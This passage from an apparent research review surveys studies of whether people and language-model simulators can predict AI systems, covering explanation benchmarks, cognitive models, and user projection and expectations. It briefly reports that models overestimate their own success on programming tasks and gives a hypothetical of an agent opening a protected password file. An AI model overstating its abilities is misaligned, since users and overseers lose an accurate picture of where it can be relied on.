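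Newer language models can act as simulators without training, because researchers can put the examples and explanations in a prompt. In *ALMANACS*, Mills and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten questions with another model's answers and asked it to predict that model's answer to a similar question. On average, none of the four kinds of explanation they tried reliably improved GPT-4's predictions.

A simulator that couldn't use explanations would give the same result. Mills and colleagues therefore tested GPT-4 on an artificial model whose workings they knew, and found that it could use good explanations. A rough description of how each part of a question affected the answer cut GPT-4's error, measured as the divergence from the true probabilities, from 0.54 to 0.30. The exact weights cut it to 0.16.

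Mills and colleagues also had ten people spend 40 hours each making predictions for 1,848 of the prompts. Overall, no explanation clearly helped either the people or GPT-4. This agreement is only weak evidence that GPT-4 can replace people, because two noisy tests can both fail to show a benefit even if they would rank useful explanations differently. On questions about hiring, some explanations helped people, while GPT-4 predicted equally well without them. GPT-4 also predicted better than people on almost every topic tested. They concluded that their benchmark is more likely to miss a useful explanation than to credit a useless one.

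### How ConSim works

*ConSim* tests concept-based explanations, which describe what a model has learned in terms of broader ideas instead of individual words in the input. Suppose a classifier reads short biographies and names each person's occupation. An explanation might be that a pattern in the classifier's internal activity responds to words such as "dentistry" and "teeth" and counts toward the answer "dentist". Different mathematical methods find different patterns, and Poché and colleagues wanted to know which patterns are most useful for predicting a classifier's answers.

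The test has three phases:

1. The simulator reads a description of the task and the possible answers, such as a list of occupations. In some versions, it also sees which concepts count most toward each answer.
2. It reads 20 texts with the classifier's answers. In some versions, it also sees which concepts mattered for each text.
3. It predicts the classifier's answers for 20 new texts, without explanations.

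The score is the share of predictions that match the classifier's answers. The classifier gets about half of the texts wrong, so a simulator that always gives the true answer should score about 50%.

Explanations made no significant difference to GPT-4o mini's score as a simulator when it could see the real class names. Poché and colleagues suspected that it was ignoring the concepts and classifying the texts itself, so they hid the names in other versions of the test, replacing "Surgeon" with "Class_0". The simulator then had to work out what Class_0 meant from the examples and explanations, and explanations clearly raised its score.

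The explanation methods ranked in much the same order with GPT-4o mini and two of Google's Gemini models, and non-negative matrix factorization came first with all three. But Poché and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proof the ranking would be the same with people.

### The 2026 replication

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues repeated the test with new classifiers, six datasets and four newer simulators from the Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Llama families. They also added feature attributions and written reasons. The concept methods ranked in broadly the same order as before, but the researchers found two ways the scores can mislead.

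#### High scores without explanations

With class names visible, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets even when the prompt contained only the task and the names. They had seen no explanations and none of the classifier's answers. Since half the test texts are classifier errors, the score is:

score = 0.5 × (share of correct answers matched) + 0.5 × (share of errors matched)

A simulator that matched every correct answer would get 0.5 from the first part. To reach 0.7, it would need another 0.2 from the second part, which means matching 0.2/0.5, or 40%, of the classifier's errors. If it matched only 90% of the correct answers, it would have to match 50% of the errors.

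A simulator that knows nothing about the classifier can predict its errors only by making the same mistakes. Some texts are probably ambiguous or mislabeled, such as a surgeon's biography that reads like a physician's. If the simulator misreads these texts the same way the classifier does, it can score well above 50%, even on a balanced test.

On IMDB movie reviews, it was clearer that the simulators were judging the reviews for themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Given only the class names, they agreed with the true label more than 90% of the time but with the classifier only about half the time.

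Explanations changed the scores very little. For Qwen, Gemma and Phi, concept explanations generally raised the average score by one to three percentage points. Feature attributions produced a significant gain only for Qwen, and written reasons produced no significant gain for any simulator. Llama, the weakest of the four, mostly did worse with explanations.

Even the quality of the concepts seemed to matter little. In a test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked "dentist" to words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another produced only evidence against "dentist", with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor". Both methods averaged 0.712. Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's answer even when it disagreed generally lowered its score.

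Poché and colleagues suggest that the simulators relied mostly on what they already knew about the task. The explanations may have contained little that the simulators needed, and the researchers don't claim that the simulators ignored them. Explanations helped most on a dataset with labels that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly was less effective.

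Qwen, Gemma and Phi made the same prediction about 85% of the time. Simulators that solve the task themselves will often agree with one another, so their agreement is weak evidence that they predict the way people do.

#### An explanation that gives away the labels

Hiding the class names prevents the simulator from answering directly, but the explanation may reveal them, which is a form of label leakage. To test for this, the researchers made an explanation in which the only concept for each class was the class's real name. For example, it linked Class_0 to the concept "surgeon" but contained nothing about how the classifier tells surgeons from physicians.

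With class names hidden, this empty explanation beat every real method, with an average score 0.022 higher than the best of them and 0.138 higher than no explanation. With the names visible, it scored only 0.002 higher than no explanation, a difference that was not significant. The explanation had helped the simulator translate Class_0 into "surgeon", so that it could again classify the biographies itself.

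Removing class names from explanations would not solve the problem, because related words can also reveal the classes. The concept that includes "Dentistry" and "teeth" may accurately describe what the classifier responds to, but it also lets the simulator identify which class is "dentist". A method could therefore rank first on this test because its concepts are the most recognizable, even if they are not the most informative.

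#### The researchers' recommendations

Poché and colleagues recommend including more classifier errors in the test. For example, a simulator that matches all of the classifier's correct answers and 40% of its errors would score 0.70 if the classifier got half the texts wrong, but only 0.52 if it got 80% wrong. They also recommend comparing real explanations with one that only leaks the labels, and using new or difficult tasks that simulators can't solve from prior knowledge.

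They advise researchers to use several simulators, favor the more capable ones and report each one's results separately. Tests should also have enough repetitions to give stable scores, and reports should include the size of each effect as well as its significance. With enough repetitions, even a gain of one percentage point can be statistically significant, though it may make no practical difference.

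The simulators in the replication had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they can also solve more tasks on their own, so a stronger simulator may not remove the shortcut.

### Programs built to reason as people do

Other researchers build simulators from theories of how people think. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) models how people use a heatmap to guess an image classifier's answer. It proposes that people start by expecting the classifier to give the answer they would give. They then compare the heatmap with the one they would have drawn for each possible answer, and shift toward the answer whose heatmap matches best.

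The theory expresses this with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief in light of new evidence. Up to a scaling factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

belief after seeing the heatmap = belief before × fit

The fit depends on the similarity between the AI's heatmap and the one people would draw, which runs from 0 to 1:

fit = λ × e^(−λ × (1 − similarity))

The number λ sets how quickly the fit falls as the two heatmaps become less alike. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI will label a photograph "toaster" and a 30% chance of "quill". The heatmap has a similarity of 0.8 to the regions people would mark for a quill and 0.3 to those for a toaster. If λ is 3, the heatmap fits "quill" about 4.5 times as well as "toaster", and the probability of "quill" rises from 30% to about 66%.

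To test the theory, the researchers used 89 images, 59 of which the AI had misclassified. One group of 41 people guessed the AI's answers without heatmaps, and their guesses were used as the starting beliefs. Two other groups, of 65 and 72 people, marked the regions they thought mattered for each possible label. A final group of 46 people guessed the AI's answers with the heatmaps.

Without heatmaps, people expected the AI to be right 73% of the time. Heatmaps improved their predictions by about 14 percentage points when the AI was wrong and made them slightly worse when it was right. The theory reproduced this pattern. Across the images, the accuracy it predicted for people correlated at .86 with their actual accuracy, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

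Part of that correlation comes from people's starting beliefs, which the researchers had measured directly. People find it easier to predict the AI when it is right, with or without a heatmap. But the full theory matched people's responses significantly better than their starting beliefs alone did, so it captured some of the effect of the heatmaps.

Yang and colleagues' method still needs people to guess the AI's answers and mark every image. Researchers could then use these data to estimate how people would respond to other kinds of heatmap for the same images, which would make comparing heatmap methods cheaper.

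#### CoAX and the Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model

CoAX simulates people who use explanations of an AI's decisions about tabular data. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim first listened to 20 students think aloud as they predicted an AI's answers. Some students saw only how important each attribute was, while others also saw which answer each one favored. The researchers then wrote a program for each way of reasoning they heard, such as adding up the evidence for each answer or recalling similar cases. To imitate forgetting, the programs become less likely to retrieve a case as time passes.

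The researchers compared these programs with the 335 online participants, who predicted AI decisions about wine quality, forest types or people's incomes. They matched each participant to the program and settings that best fit that person's answers. In each condition, simulated participants based on these matches were about as accurate on average as the real ones, with a correlation of .988.

The researchers had fitted the programs to the same people's answers, so that figure shows only that a few simple strategies can reproduce the averages, not that CoAX can predict how new people will respond to a new explanation. CoAX fitted individual answers better than three standard machine-learning programs. But on a measure that penalizes adjustable settings, two of those programs did better than CoAX for people who saw which answer each attribute favored.

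CoAX is perhaps more useful for finding out why an explanation fails. When people could see only how important each attribute was, a strategy that ignored the explanation best matched 22% to 35% of test sessions, depending on the dataset. When they could also see which answer each attribute favored, the strategy of adding up the evidence best matched every session. A designer could use this result to decide what an explanation should show. Bin Rawshan and colleagues recommend CoAX for forming hypotheses and say that conclusive claims still require studies with real users.

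*Rules or Weights?*, by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, introduced the Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model, which also chooses between strategies. It weighs the chance that a strategy will give the right answer against the time it takes. The researchers took the strategies from 24 students who thought aloud, and tested the model against that study's 340 participants, who had used a decision tree, a list of weights or a mixture of both.

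Across 12 combinations of dataset, explanation and test condition, the model's accuracy at predicting the AI's answers correlated at .91 with people's, and the typical difference was 1.8 percentage points. On a harder task, in which people had to change one attribute to change the AI's answer, the correlation was .72 and the typical difference was 5.5 points. When simulating people who had the decision tree, the model reused an earlier change in about 43% of these harder trials, which was quick but often wrong.

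### When a simulator's ranking is evidence about people

A simulator used to rank explanations has to match people on how much each explanation helps, not just on their answers. For example, a simulator might do poorly on the same questions as people but benefit from different explanations. Its accuracy would then correlate highly with theirs, but it could still rank the explanations incorrectly.

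A direct check would be to ask people and the simulator the same questions, with and without each of several explanations, and compare how much the explanations improve their accuracy. At least one explanation would need to clearly help people. Mills and colleagues made a similar comparison, but none of their explanations clearly helped overall, so there was little basis for ranking them.

Other evidence is mixed. Poché and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bombassei De Bona and colleagues in which language models' results tended to correlate with people's. But in Hong and Roth's January 2026 study of GPT-4's explanations, the language model's predictions agreed with the students' only about 60% of the time.

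Another difference is that a language model can refer back to everything in its prompt, while people forget. People predicted the mushroom classifier's outputs less accurately when they had to remember the decision tree than when they could see it. A language model with the tree in its prompt would not show this drop in accuracy, but the Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model can reproduce it because it simulates forgetting.

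If an explanation improves a language model's predictions and the researchers have ruled out shortcuts and label leakage, the explanation probably contains useful information about the system, though people may still fail to notice or use it. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured with five language models are evidence of this kind. If an explanation doesn't help, that means little unless the predicting model had room to improve and is known to be able to use a good explanation of the same type.

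The cognitive models give more direct evidence about people, but only for tasks and explanations similar to those in the original studies. The strategies in CoAX came from students reading five attributes at a time, and an expert or someone reading a long written explanation might reason differently. Researchers would need new think-aloud sessions to find out.

For now, simulators are best suited to narrowing a long list of explanations before researchers test a few on people. Researchers could also include in the human test an explanation that the simulator ranked poorly. If people find it as useful as the top-ranked ones, the simulator may have wrongly rejected other explanations too.

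## What makes an AI system easy or hard to predict?

Most of the studies so far tested one or two systems and varied what people learned about them. Popowski and colleagues instead varied the system and gave people no explanations. They assigned 1,250 people to 25 algorithms that ranked social media posts, with about 50 people per algorithm. People predicted five of the algorithms with about 80% accuracy or better, and most of the rest at close to chance. A low prediction score can therefore come from the system itself as well as from a poor explanation.

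### Available, compact and aligned

Each participant studied a feed of political posts from Twitter/X for at least a minute. The posts showed their text, date, likes, views, replies and retweets. Participants then saw pairs of new posts, one from the top eighth of the algorithm's ranking and one from the bottom eighth, and picked the one they thought the algorithm would rank higher. They got feedback on 10 practice pairs but not on the 30 test pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

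The study tested a theory that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions. It must be available, meaning that the idea behind it comes readily to mind. Ranking by likes is available because every post displays its likes, but ranking by the share of odd digits in the like count is not. The algorithm must also be compact, so that people can grasp it as a single idea. Ranking by date is compact, but an algorithm that favors good writing in some posts and bad writing in others, depending on how many likes they have, is not. Finally, it must be aligned, meaning that it applies the idea the way the person would. Ranking by date meets this condition because people and algorithms identify the same post as the newer of two, but a classifier that ranked posts by how caring they were was too inaccurate on political posts to match people's judgment.

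Participants averaged 85% on algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% on the others. They scored 79.6% on the hardest algorithm in the first group and 61.6% on the easiest in the second. The algorithm's internal complexity mattered much less. Participants could predict how GPT-4o, a large language model, ranked posts by writing quality, but they did little better than chance with a simple formula that ranked posts by commas as a share of all punctuation, because hardly anyone thought of commas.

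Most of the difficulty was in finding the rule, since people whose written description fully matched the algorithm predicted correctly 97.5% of the time. For the five predictable algorithms, 61% of people described the rule completely or largely correctly, compared with fewer than 1% for the other twenty. Many relied on familiar features instead. Among people whose algorithm ignored likes, views and other signs of engagement, 44% believed it used them. More than 50 people added features to a simple rule when practice questions contradicted it. One participant ended up with a rule involving views, retweets, the date and whether the post mentioned Trump or Biden, but didn't specify how these combined, which made the rule hard to disprove and hard to use.

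### Correct predictions from a wrong rule

About 8% of participants predicted with at least 80% accuracy using a rule that had little or nothing in common with the real one. One woman got 87% right by putting the post with fewer words on top, although her algorithm subtracted twenty times a post's retweets from its likes and divided the result by its views. Two others scored almost perfectly by ranking posts that were 15 to 17 days old lower, although their algorithm counted first-person pronouns.

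These rules worked because features of the posts were correlated. Ranking the posts by replies or retweets always gave the same answer as ranking them by likes. Picking the less toxic post agreed with the writing-quality algorithm on 85% of pairs, which may be why people predicted that algorithm well even though comparatively few described it completely.

A wrong rule of this kind fails when the posts change. In an earlier version of the study, one algorithm ranked posts by likes divided by views. The researchers had classed it as not compact, but participants predicted it significantly better than chance. Simulations showed that the participants' wrong rules could account for their success. When the researchers ran another study with posts on which those rules didn't work, accuracy fell.

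### How much does the theory explain?

The alignment condition is nearly circular, because a person who has the right idea and applies it the way the algorithm does will by definition give the same answers as the algorithm. For example, someone can predict GPT-4o's ratings of writing quality by judging the writing themselves, which is the task-solving shortcut. The theory therefore largely amounts to the claim that people can predict systems that judge as they do.

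The other two conditions are more informative. The comma formula contains no errors, and anyone who knew about it could apply it, but almost nobody discovered it. If the theory is right, telling people the rule in one sentence should make this algorithm easy to predict. The experiment did not test that, because everyone had to work out the rule alone.

The researchers also classified the 25 algorithms by argument rather than measurement. For example, they classed achievement as an available idea because people often discuss how social media rewards posts about success. They classed references to time as unavailable because nobody would expect a feed to use them. Yet participants correctly predicted the time-related algorithm slightly more than 60% of the time, one of the two best results among the algorithms that failed a condition. Popowski and colleagues suggest a fairer way to measure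 availability: ask people to list plausible rules after seeing a feed, and count how often they list the real one.

The researchers' choice of algorithms also matters. After the earlier study partly contradicted the theory, they dropped the likes-divided-by-views algorithm, in part because a rule with two features fell into a gray area. They preregistered the new study and disclosed the change, but it made the test of the theory easier. Some of the remaining algorithms are contrived, as the researchers acknowledge. Several include random noise, which limits how accurately even someone who knows the rule can predict the results. With clear-cut algorithms and pairs of posts from opposite extremes, a wide gap between the groups is less surprising. Real feeds mix many signals and adapt to each user, and none of the 25 algorithms did both.

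The study establishes that people can predict a system too complex for anyone to trace, but it provides less evidence about whether they can predict its mistakes. If a system usually agrees with its users, they can easily predict it when it is right by their standards, but that agreement doesn't help them find the cases where it fails. Popowski and colleagues expect that predicting errors will often require some knowledge of how a system works inside.

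### Generalizing from one answer to the next

People who use a general-purpose language model usually see it answer a few questions and guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, called this inference the human generalization function. In their survey, people estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including arithmetic, law and moral reasoning.

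Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's mind, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would. They later used it to predict how people would respond to new pairs. The model predicted, on average, a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. A wrong answer to an easy question tended to lower people's expectations for harder ones, while a right answer changed little.

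When users generalize from a few answers, a better model can be less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. After a few questions, a user trusts the weaker model only with arithmetic, and all its answers are right. The same user sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem, assumes that it can do any math, and asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, so a third of its answers are wrong.

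To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues compared the beliefs that BERT predicted with the answers of eight language models. If *b* is a person's belief that the model will answer correctly, each question scores:

*b* if the model is right, or α(1 − *b*) if it is wrong

The number α sets how much mistakes matter. It is 1 for a user who relies on the model when at least 50% confident, and 99 for one who requires 99% confidence. Average scores run from 0 to 1 after rescaling. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored highest at the 50% threshold (0.569) and lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379). Alpaca, a small model, scored 0.466 and 0.392. A likely reason for GPT-4's low score at the 99% threshold is that people see more successes from a capable model and generalize from them, which raises their expectations even for the questions it will fail.

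The difference at the 99% threshold is small, and the beliefs came from BERT's estimates, not from people who had watched GPT-4 at work. With α at 99, a model's score depends almost entirely on the questions it got wrong. All eight models scored 0.38 or 0.39, which is more striking because it means people would have given them a better than 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

All eight models are now obsolete, so their ranking is only of historical interest. Later work has tested the reasoning behind the ranking, with mixed results. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people project human difficulty onto AI, treating a failure on a task that humans find easy, or a success on one that humans find hard, as strong evidence of its overall ability. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues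 (2026) tested whether such failures also make people use an AI less. They ran an experiment with 577 people, planting errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of an AI's diagrams, on either easy or hard tasks. People used the AI less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. People may project human difficulty when they estimate what an AI can do and still respond mainly to its error rate when they decide whether to use it.

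People also expect an AI's abilities to rise and fall together. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it, and did not fully learn the AI's strengths and weaknesses. This expectation is still a problem because current models have uneven abilities. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) collects elementary tasks that leading models can still fail, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. A theoretical paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if users can't tell where it is reliable.

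Users can't reliably predict whether a model will succeed at a task by asking it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate.

### Projecting one's own mind

People who lack a better model of a system often use themselves as the model. Bos and colleagues found in 2019 that people who tried to predict an image classifier attributed aspects of their own perception to it, and that their predictions did not improve over several trials. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, followed this up with 149 people and a classifier that classified photographs as about baseball or not. For each of 60 photographs, participants gave their own answer, predicted the classifier's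 answer and then learned the classifier's actual answer.

The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs in each round, so a participant who always predicted the correct label would have scored 70%. People who saw only the photographs labeled about 98% of them correctly, but predicted only 64% of the classifier's answers in the last round. They knew that the classifier made mistakes but expected them on the wrong photographs, and would have done better by assuming it always agreed with them.

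Other participants also saw the four photographs that the classifier's network treated as most similar to the one in question. Their accuracy at predicting the classifier reached about 72% in the last round. Some of the more successful participants learned to set their own view aside. One had expected bats and gloves to matter but decided that the field and uniforms mattered more. But among people who saw the similar photographs, the accuracy of their own labels fell from 98.9% in the first round to between 92% and 93% afterwards. They may have begun to see the photographs partly as the classifier did.

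People can project their preferences, as well as their perception, onto a language model. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) had people make economic choices involving risk, patience, generosity and strategy, then predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. They earned a bonus for accurate predictions. On every problem, their average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also expected GPT-4o to choose as they had.

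The paper separates these two errors with a formula:

predicted AI choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + *r* × (AI's choice − average human choice)

A higher ρ means that users project more of their own tastes onto the AI, and a lower *r* means that they believe more strongly that it is like people in general. A user with an accurate picture of the AI has ρ = 0 and *r* = 1. Suppose the average person would put $50 of $100 into a risky investment, the AI would put in $80, and a cautious user would put in $20. If ρ and *r* are both 0.5, the user's prediction is the sum of half their own $20, half the average person's $50, and half the $30 gap between the AI and the average person. That comes to $50, which is $30 too low. If developers moved the AI's choice to the human average, the user would still predict $35 instead of $50, so the researchers expect people to keep projecting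 their own tastes onto better models.

Participants with more experience of generative AI did not predict GPT-4o more accurately. People projected their own tastes onto GPT-4o and onto other humans to a similar degree, but they predicted the humans' choices much better. Projection is a reasonable way to predict someone who resembles you, but GPT-4o did not resemble the participants enough for it to work well.

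### First impressions

The order in which people encounter a system's failures can also mislead them. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022), 110 students used an AI tool that searched cooking videos for actions and objects to check whether kitchen staff had followed rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The tool recognized some things reliably, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. All the students checked the same rules, but half started with rules that exposed the tool's strengths and half with rules that exposed its weaknesses.

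Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first later underestimated how well it detected the things it was good at. They also made significantly fewer mistakes when checking the rules, probably because they relied more on their own observations. Those who saw the strengths first judged those strengths more accurately but accepted more of the tool's errors.

The order affected these general impressions but not predictions of particular cases. With either order, students averaged about 60% accuracy when predicting whether the tool would match each of 12 video frames to a search. Nourani and colleagues suggest that training should begin mostly with strengths but include and explain occasional errors, though their experiment did not test such a mixture.

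Users can form an impression of a model before they use it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people read a page that gave a language model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. They then worked on three tasks with a model that was better than described, worse, or as described. Their evaluations reflected what the page led them to expect more than how the model performed. Bad impressions can also persist. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2015 study in which people avoided a forecasting algorithm after watching it work, even when they had seen it outperform a human.

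### Systems that vary, change and act for a long time

The feed algorithms that Popowski and colleagues tested did not change during the study and always gave the same post the same rank. Language models' outputs vary between runs, and random noise can make people's predictions worse without their noticing. *Humanity's First Exam* therefore counts a model as reliable on a task only if it succeeds on every repeated run, and applies the same standard to groups of closely related prompts. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on each run will almost certainly succeed at least once in five runs, but it will succeed on all five only 59% of the time. A user who saw one success and expected the same result every time would often be wrong.

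More capable models may answer different questions about the same case more consistently. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked a range of models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease. Some questions asked for the probability of disease, others for a decision, and others whether the model would accept a bet. A statistical program used a model's answers to some of the questions to infer a single number, the model's degree of belief that the patient had the disease, and predicted the other answers from it. This number accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in those other answers for the most capable models, and much less for weaker ones.

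A user who knows how likely a capable model considers a disease can therefore make a good guess at what it will recommend, however the question is worded. But the user has to learn that probability first, and the result doesn't show that people can do in their heads what the statistical program did. The result is also about the consistency of a model's answers rather than their accuracy. A model can be consistently wrong about a patient, and one that is consistent about kidney disease may still be unable to count coffee mugs.

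Updates can also make a system harder to predict, because a person's mental model describes the version they have used, and developers may replace that version without changing the product's name. There is some reason to doubt that users would notice, since the people who rated the model they were working with were influenced more by a wrong description of it than by the model itself. For the same reason, a prediction score from one version is only weak evidence about the next.

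Agents that work for hours are also harder to predict, because small errors accumulate. Someone who can predict each of an agent's steps with 95% accuracy has about a 36% chance of predicting 20 steps in a row, if the errors are independent. Most users don't need to predict every step. A programmer who relies on .gitignore to protect a password file, for example, needs to know whether the agent will ever open that file. If the agent has an independent 1% chance of opening it on each task, the prediction "it won't open the file" will be right for almost every task, but there is an 87% chance that the agent will open the file at least once in 200 tasks.

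In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals, all early adopters of AI, to write instructions for a long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. The participants gave the colleague goals and left the method open, but gave the AI detailed steps, background material and rules about when to stop and ask. One told the AI to check in at least once a day, explaining that it would otherwise "just steamroll right ahead". In general, the participants expected an AI to follow instructions literally, miss their purpose and carry on when it should pause.

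No agent carried out the instructions, so the study shows what these people believe but not whether they are right. The beliefs may also be hard to correct, because an agent that receives a complete list of steps has little opportunity to show whether it could have worked out the purpose alone. A user who always writes such lists could keep an outdated mental model through many successful projects. To test that model, a researcher could give agents the shorter instructions written for colleagues and have users predict where the agents will stop, ask questions or make mistakes.

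## Do explanations and disclosures help people predict AI systems?

In most controlled experiments, people who see explanations of an AI system's answers predict its later answers only a few percentage points better than people who don't, and often no better at all. Heatmaps have helped a lot in a few cases, mainly when a system relied on something easy to highlight. In an early experiment, practice with feedback helped far more than any explanation tested. The studies of confidence scores and published descriptions covered below mostly measured other outcomes, such as task performance, so they provide less evidence about prediction.

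### Explanations of single answers

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu et al., 2018) tested a system named Vicki that answered questions about photographs, such as "What color is the umbrella?" Vicki made some errors regularly. When asked for the color of a small object, it might give the main color in the picture, and it often answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed.

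The study had 280 online participants. Some predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, and others picked its exact answer from a list. Each person saw a single question paired with 100 photographs, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some also saw an explanation during practice, the test, or both. The explanation was either a bar chart of Vicki's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves), a map of the words and image regions it weighted most, or a Grad-CAM heatmap. None of the explanations significantly improved either kind of prediction.

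The heatmaps did contain some information about Vicki's failures. A program trained on the questions and photographs predicted success or failure with 65% accuracy, while one trained on the questions and heatmaps reached 73%. But the programs learned from far more examples than any participant saw. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

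*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) had a better result with the same kind of system. Participants saw a picture, a question and some explanations, and predicted whether the system would answer correctly. The explanations improved their predictions on questions that the system got wrong. This is encouraging because errors are usually the hardest cases to predict. But explanations that only made people doubt the system more would also improve predictions on errors, while making predictions on correct answers worse. The improvement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well participants predicted the system's correct answers.

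#### Five methods for text and tables

*Evaluating Explainable AI* compared five explanation methods on two models, one that judged movie reviews and one that predicted whether people earned over $50,000. LIME weights individual words or facts. Anchor gives a short rule that nearly always leads to the same answer. The prototype method shows the most similar case the model has learned, and the decision boundary method shows a series of edits that would change the answer. The composite method combines all four. The table gives the change in students' accuracy after they saw the explanations, in percentage points, with the margin of error.

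| Method | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only the prototype method's gain in counterfactual simulation was statistically significant. When the researchers grouped the same responses by type of data instead, the only significant result was LIME's 11-point gain on the income data. Two of the 20 comparisons were therefore significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The margins of error on the other results are too wide to rule out a benefit. The composite method's effect on counterfactual simulation, for example, could be anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 17.

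The gains averaged about 6 points in counterfactual simulation and almost zero in forward simulation. Students in the counterfactual test could see the explanation of the original case while they predicted the changed one, but in the forward test they had to remember what they had learned from earlier cases. Explanations may therefore help people reason about the case in front of them without teaching them much they can use later, though the small number of students makes this conclusion tentative.

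#### Heatmaps of cats and horses

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested heatmaps on a system that recognized objects in photographs. Sixty-four people with technical backgrounds predicted whether the system would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. For each one, they could study 12 similar photographs and the system's results, half of which were wrong. Participants who also saw heatmaps of these examples predicted 60.7% of the new results correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph out of 14.

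Neither group did well. The system detected the animal in question, rightly or wrongly, in 10 of the 14 photographs, so anyone who always answered yes would have scored 71%. Participants expected the system to be right 67% of the time, but it was right on only 43% of these photographs.

The heatmaps seem to have mainly helped people predict the system's errors. When the system missed an animal, people with heatmaps predicted the miss 44% of the time, compared with about 30% for people without them (a figure implied by the overall average). The two groups did about equally well at predicting correct detections. However, the test included no photographs in which the system correctly found nothing, and Alqaraawi and colleagues say their design does not support conclusions about particular kinds of error.

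Heatmaps had a much clearer effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the system responded to. Features that a heatmap can mark, such as legs or ears, made up 84% of those listed by people with heatmaps and 55% of those listed by people without. But someone who knows that legs matter still doesn't know how much they matter, or what the system will do when the legs are hidden. A heatmap also can't mark a property of the whole picture, such as its contrast.

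#### Where to look and what to look for

Colin and colleagues gathered data from 1,150 people, 723 of whom passed the screening for the three main comparisons. On the photographs of huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM raised accuracy from 63% to 84%, and two of the other five heatmap methods raised it by about 15 points each. Three methods helped on the leaves, but of these, only SmoothGrad had also helped on the dogs. Grad-CAM, the best method for the dogs, made no significant difference on the leaves.

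On the leaves, the heatmaps mostly made people learn faster. After five examples, people with the three helpful kinds of heatmap were 12 to 13 points ahead of people without heatmaps. After 15 examples, they were only 4 to 8 points ahead, because the others were catching up. On the dogs, Grad-CAM's advantage stayed at around 20 points.

The third comparison used red foxes and kit foxes, which the system often confused. None of the six methods helped people predict its answers. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which part of an image the system used, but not which features of that part mattered. Location was enough in the husky comparison, because a heatmap over the snow reveals that the system is not using the dog. But a heatmap over a fox's ears doesn't show whether their shape, size or color determined the answer.

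To test this, the researchers used a program to measure how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. The heatmaps helped less when the regions looked more similar, and the regions for the foxes looked very similar whichever method produced the heatmaps. The explanation is plausible, but the study had only three sets of images, and other differences among them could have produced the same pattern.

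#### What newer studies add

More recent experiments also had mixed results. Koujalgi and colleagues tested explanations of a game-playing agent, and Hong and Roth tested GPT-4's explanations of itself in a January study. Neither set of explanations clearly improved people's predictions. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that a decision tree helped people more when they could see it on the screen than when they had to remember it, which fits the difference between forward and counterfactual simulation in the table above.

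Many coding agents now display their reasoning as they work, which users could treat as an explanation. In *Useful but Unwieldy*, Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 36 software engineers about this reasoning and interviewed four of them.

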